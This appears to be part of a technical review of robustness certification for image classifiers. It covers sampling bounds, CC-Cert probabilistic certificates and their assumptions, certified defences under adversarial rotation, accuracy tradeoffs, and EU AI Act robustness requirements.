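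If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 3,000 tests produce no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n tests without an error is about 3/n. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

If each test uses a new form and a new angle, the limit applies to forms and angles together, but if all 3,000 tests use the same form, it applies only to that form. The tests must also resemble real use. A limit measured with angles of up to 2 degrees doesn't hold for a scanner that skews forms by 5 degrees. Testing on 3,000 successive frames of one video also provides far less evidence than testing on 3,000 independent pictures.

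For uses like this, sampling has an advantage over proof. A proof about rotation covers only the rotation formula, while a tester who feeds real forms through the real scanner measures the effect of everything the scanner does, including its blur and uneven lighting.

Sampling requires many tests when the tolerable error rate is very low. Checking a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without an error, and checking a limit of one in a billion takes 3 billion.

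### Probabilistic certificates

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to reach very low failure probabilities with far fewer tests. They use how much the network's output changes under each transformation, as well as whether the label changes. For each picture, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the network's probability for every label on the original picture, and let d be half the gap between the two highest. If they are 0.70 and 0.20, d is 0.25.
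2. Apply 200 random transformations. For each, record Z, the largest change in any label's probability. While Z is below d, the label can't change, because the top probability stays above 0.45 and all the others stay below it.
3. Bound the chance that Z reaches d, using the inequality P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td). It holds for every positive number t. The program estimates the average E(e^(tZ)) from the 200 draws and keeps the t that gives the lowest bound.
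4. Repeat all this 30 times, take the highest of the 30 bounds, and divide it by 0.9. This is a margin in case the draws underestimate the average.

CC-Cert uses 6,000 transformed copies of each picture. Counting errors among 6,000 copies could never give an upper bound on the probability of failure below about 0.05%, but CC-Cert reports bounds as low as one in 10 billion. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees, an ordinarily trained network had a bound that low on 64.6% of 500 test pictures. It classified 73.4% correctly at every angle on a coarse grid. CC-Cert also leaves the network unchanged, so everyday predictions don't require the many runs per picture that randomised smoothing needs.

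Training also affects how many pictures have a bound that low. On MNIST with rotations within 50 degrees, the share was 11.6% for the ordinary network and 97.0% for one trained on transformed pictures.

The very low limits depend on the theorem's assumption that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean, which can't be verified from the draws. For example, a network might get a picture wrong at one angle in 10,000, with Z at 0.9 there and 0.05 at all other angles. There is a 55% chance that 6,000 draws miss every failing angle (0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰). If they do, each recorded Z is 0.05, and with d at 0.25 the program reports a failure probability of practically zero instead of one in 10,000. The picture violates the assumption, but the 6,000 results would not show this. Narrow failing intervals are a realistic concern, since Engstrom and colleagues found failing angles scattered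 across the range.

Two rows in the published results suggest that this may have happened. For scaling combined with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, 10.4% of pictures had a failure bound below one in 10 billion, but only 10.2% were correct at every setting on the grid. On MNIST the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. If both figures cover the same 500 pictures, at least one CIFAR-10 picture and two MNIST pictures had a near-zero failure bound but failed on a coarse grid. An underestimated average seems at least as likely an explanation as a grid point landing by chance in a tiny failing region, or the grid and the random draws covering slightly different ranges.

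Pautov and colleagues present CC-Cert as a guarantee for random transformations and leave the worst case to future work. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses CC-Cert to evaluate compressed networks, but also warns that an underestimate could lead to false certification. Getting a limit of one in 1,000 by counting errors requires much weaker assumptions about the network than getting a limit of one in 10 billion from CC-Cert.

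### When an adversary chooses the angle

A limit on the error rate over random angles does not protect against someone who chooses the angle. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, an error rate of 0.1% corresponds to 0.06 degrees of the range. A person trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can rotate it in steps that small until one version passes. The filter's operator therefore needs to know that no angle will get the picture through.

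The adversary's control over the setting also matters. Someone who tilts a printed sign in front of a moving car can't hold the angle at which the camera sees it to within 0.06 degrees, so a very narrow failing interval is much less useful to them. Such physical attacks lie between random disturbance and the worst case, and a dense random test may be adequate for some of them.

### When a rare failure is intolerable

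Other systems face no adversary but can't tolerate even a very rare failure. Testing them on random rotations alone would be feasible, since a computer processing 1,000 pictures per second could test 3 billion rotated copies in about 35 days. Collecting and labelling 3 billion independent real pictures is much harder.

A proof removes the need to sample angles, but this second difficulty remains because certified accuracy is measured on a set of test pictures and only estimates what will happen on new ones. Even if a classifier had certificates for all of 3,000 test pictures, we would know only that fewer than about 0.1% of new pictures are likely to lack one.

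Certified accuracies are also still far from 100% on anything harder than handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Li and colleagues has a proof for fewer than two in three pictures under rotations of up to 30 degrees, which is too few to support a safety case. A more realistic design would act only on certified answers and pass every other picture to a person or a backup system.

That design needs what Fischer and colleagues call an individual guarantee, which most methods for interpolated rotations don't give. Slow certification is another obstacle. For now, certificates are more useful for judging a classifier before deployment than for checking its answers afterwards.

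Randomised smoothing can still suit such systems, even though each of its certificates carries a small chance of error, usually 0.1%, because this chance can be greatly reduced with little loss of provable radius. If all 10,000 votes on a picture agree, lowering the permitted chance of error from 0.1% to one in a billion shrinks the largest provable radius only from about 3.2σ to 2.9σ. Cohen and colleagues, who work on runway detection, still exclude smoothing because they require deterministic guarantees. This is a choice about what kind of evidence to accept, since the chance of error can be made so small.

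### Certificates cover only a stated change

A certificate for rotations within 30 degrees doesn't cover a rotation of 31 degrees, rain, glare or a dirty lens. Durand and colleagues criticise earlier work for this limited coverage, saying that pixel noise and flat transformations such as rotation and scaling are only a small part of what can happen while a camera forms an image. Their own proofs for a moving camera assume a mostly flat scene, known lens distortion and nothing passing in front of the object. If the camera only turns in place, their formula also holds for scenes that are not flat.

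The limits are strict even for pixel noise. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how far a guarantee in one norm extends to another. By this formula, an ℓ2 guarantee of radius 1 on a CIFAR-10 picture covers noise on every pixel value only up to 1/√3072, which is less than 5 of the 255 brightness levels.

Researchers have tried to certify classifiers against more kinds of image change. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Changing the numbers in one direction might add a weather effect, and changing them in another might close a person's eyes. The method certifies a classifier along such a direction. The proof covers only the pictures that the generative model produces, and real rain may look different from the rain in those pictures.

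Certificates cover only a few kinds of change, which is a good reason not to treat them as general safety guarantees. It is a weaker reason to prefer testing, because tests also cover only the changes the tester tried. A sensible evaluation would use proofs for the few changes that have exact formulas and tests on real pictures for the rest.

### Is the guarantee worth the lost accuracy?

Certified classifiers usually get more unaltered pictures wrong than undefended classifiers do, so whether they make fewer errors overall depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an adversary rotates a share q of the pictures by up to 30 degrees, the rest are unaltered, and every error does equal harm. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier of Li and colleagues is 6 points less accurate than the undefended network on unaltered pictures and at least 42 points more accurate on attacked ones. It therefore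 makes fewer errors whenever q is above about 12%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the certified classifier is the better choice once q is above about 1.4%.

On ImageNet, the certified defence is a very poor tradeoff. The certified classifier's accuracy is 28 points lower on unaltered pictures and less than one point higher under the strongest attacks tried, so it would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 97% of pictures were under attack.

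Both calculations compare the certified classifier with an undefended network. Someone who doesn't need a lower bound would probably do better with worst-of-10 training than with either. The case for certification is strongest when the lower bound itself is valuable, for instance when an engineer has to justify relying on the classifier.

### A certificate can accompany a wrong answer

A certificate proves that the label stays the same, but the label can still be wrong. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker can alter a picture so that a certified classifier mislabels it and still issues a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every picture. It would earn a certificate every time and be useless.

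Published certified accuracies avoid this problem by counting only correct labels. But when a classifier is in use, nobody has the true label to check against, so a certified answer may be stable but wrong. Li and colleagues' rotation classifier mislabels more than half of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and some of those wrong labels may be just as stable as the right ones.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information an operator gets from a certification method is that a certificate is missing. This seems too strong for rotation. If a certificate proves that the original picture would have received the same label as the rotated one, the operator can rule out the rotation as the cause of any error, though the classifier may still be wrong for another reason.

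### Could certification make a system less secure?

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards, such as monitoring and human checks. They compare this to differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding random noise, and where a mathematical guarantee can end up being used as advertising.

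They accept that any proven improvement helps, even if protection is incomplete, but think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the reply that researchers write for technical readers, who can be expected to understand the limits, and answer that such claims eventually reach people who don't. Both answers concern how people present and use certificates. These are good reasons to state the range and the transformation next to every certified figure, and to keep other safeguards in place, but they don't show that a system with a certified classifier is less robust than the same system without one.

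They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where there are no errors and can search elsewhere, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. Seeing the certificates could be a real help to an attacker using pixel noise, who has thousands of values to adjust. It probably matters much less for a single rotation angle, since an attacker can try thousands of angles with little computation anyway.

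### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of such systems, including safety components in transport and AI in robot-assisted surgery. An app that sorts holiday photographs would not normally count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it does not require proof. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article names adversarial examples but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". It also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, so a provider could meet part of the duty without changing the classifier.

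The article does not prevent a provider from offering a proof as evidence, but testing is the more obvious route. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. The guide is an interpretation and has no legal force.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under Annex I, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amendment also took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

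The delay gives European standards bodies time to finish technical standards. A system that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, so the standards could matter more in practice than the wording of the article. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the legal provisions and aim to help the standards connect legal terms such as "robustness" with what machine learning researchers measure. Sampling would be enough if a standard required average accuracy under realistic disturbances, but a finite test could not fully establish worst-case accuracy over a range of angles.

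The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets out how to use formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques, to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them. The proposal sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to the separate branches of aviation through a second proposal in 2026. As a proposal, it did not itself require anyone to prove a classifier robust.

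Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, write that regulated industries require formal robustness guarantees. That goes well beyond the wording of Article 15. It may be a fair prediction for aviation, where a system has to be certified before it flies, but it comes from people who develop such proofs.

### How close are certified defences to real use?

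In 2025, Cullen and colleagues judged that certification research was still at a low level of technology readiness. They name several practical obstacles. Papers rarely report time, memory and hardware needs clearly enough for a buyer to compare methods. An annual competition compares verification tools under common conditions, but it covers proofs that carry bounds through a network and leaves out randomised smoothing. Most certified results come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and may not carry over to a company's own pictures.

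A certified defence also needs reliable software, because a correct proof doesn't help if the program that computes the certificate contains an error. Cullen and colleagues suggest that certification needs something like OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs behind it.

Work on runway pictures is also at an early stage. Durand and colleagues found few proofs for a runway classifier that had no robustness training, so a natural next experiment would be to train one with certification in mind.
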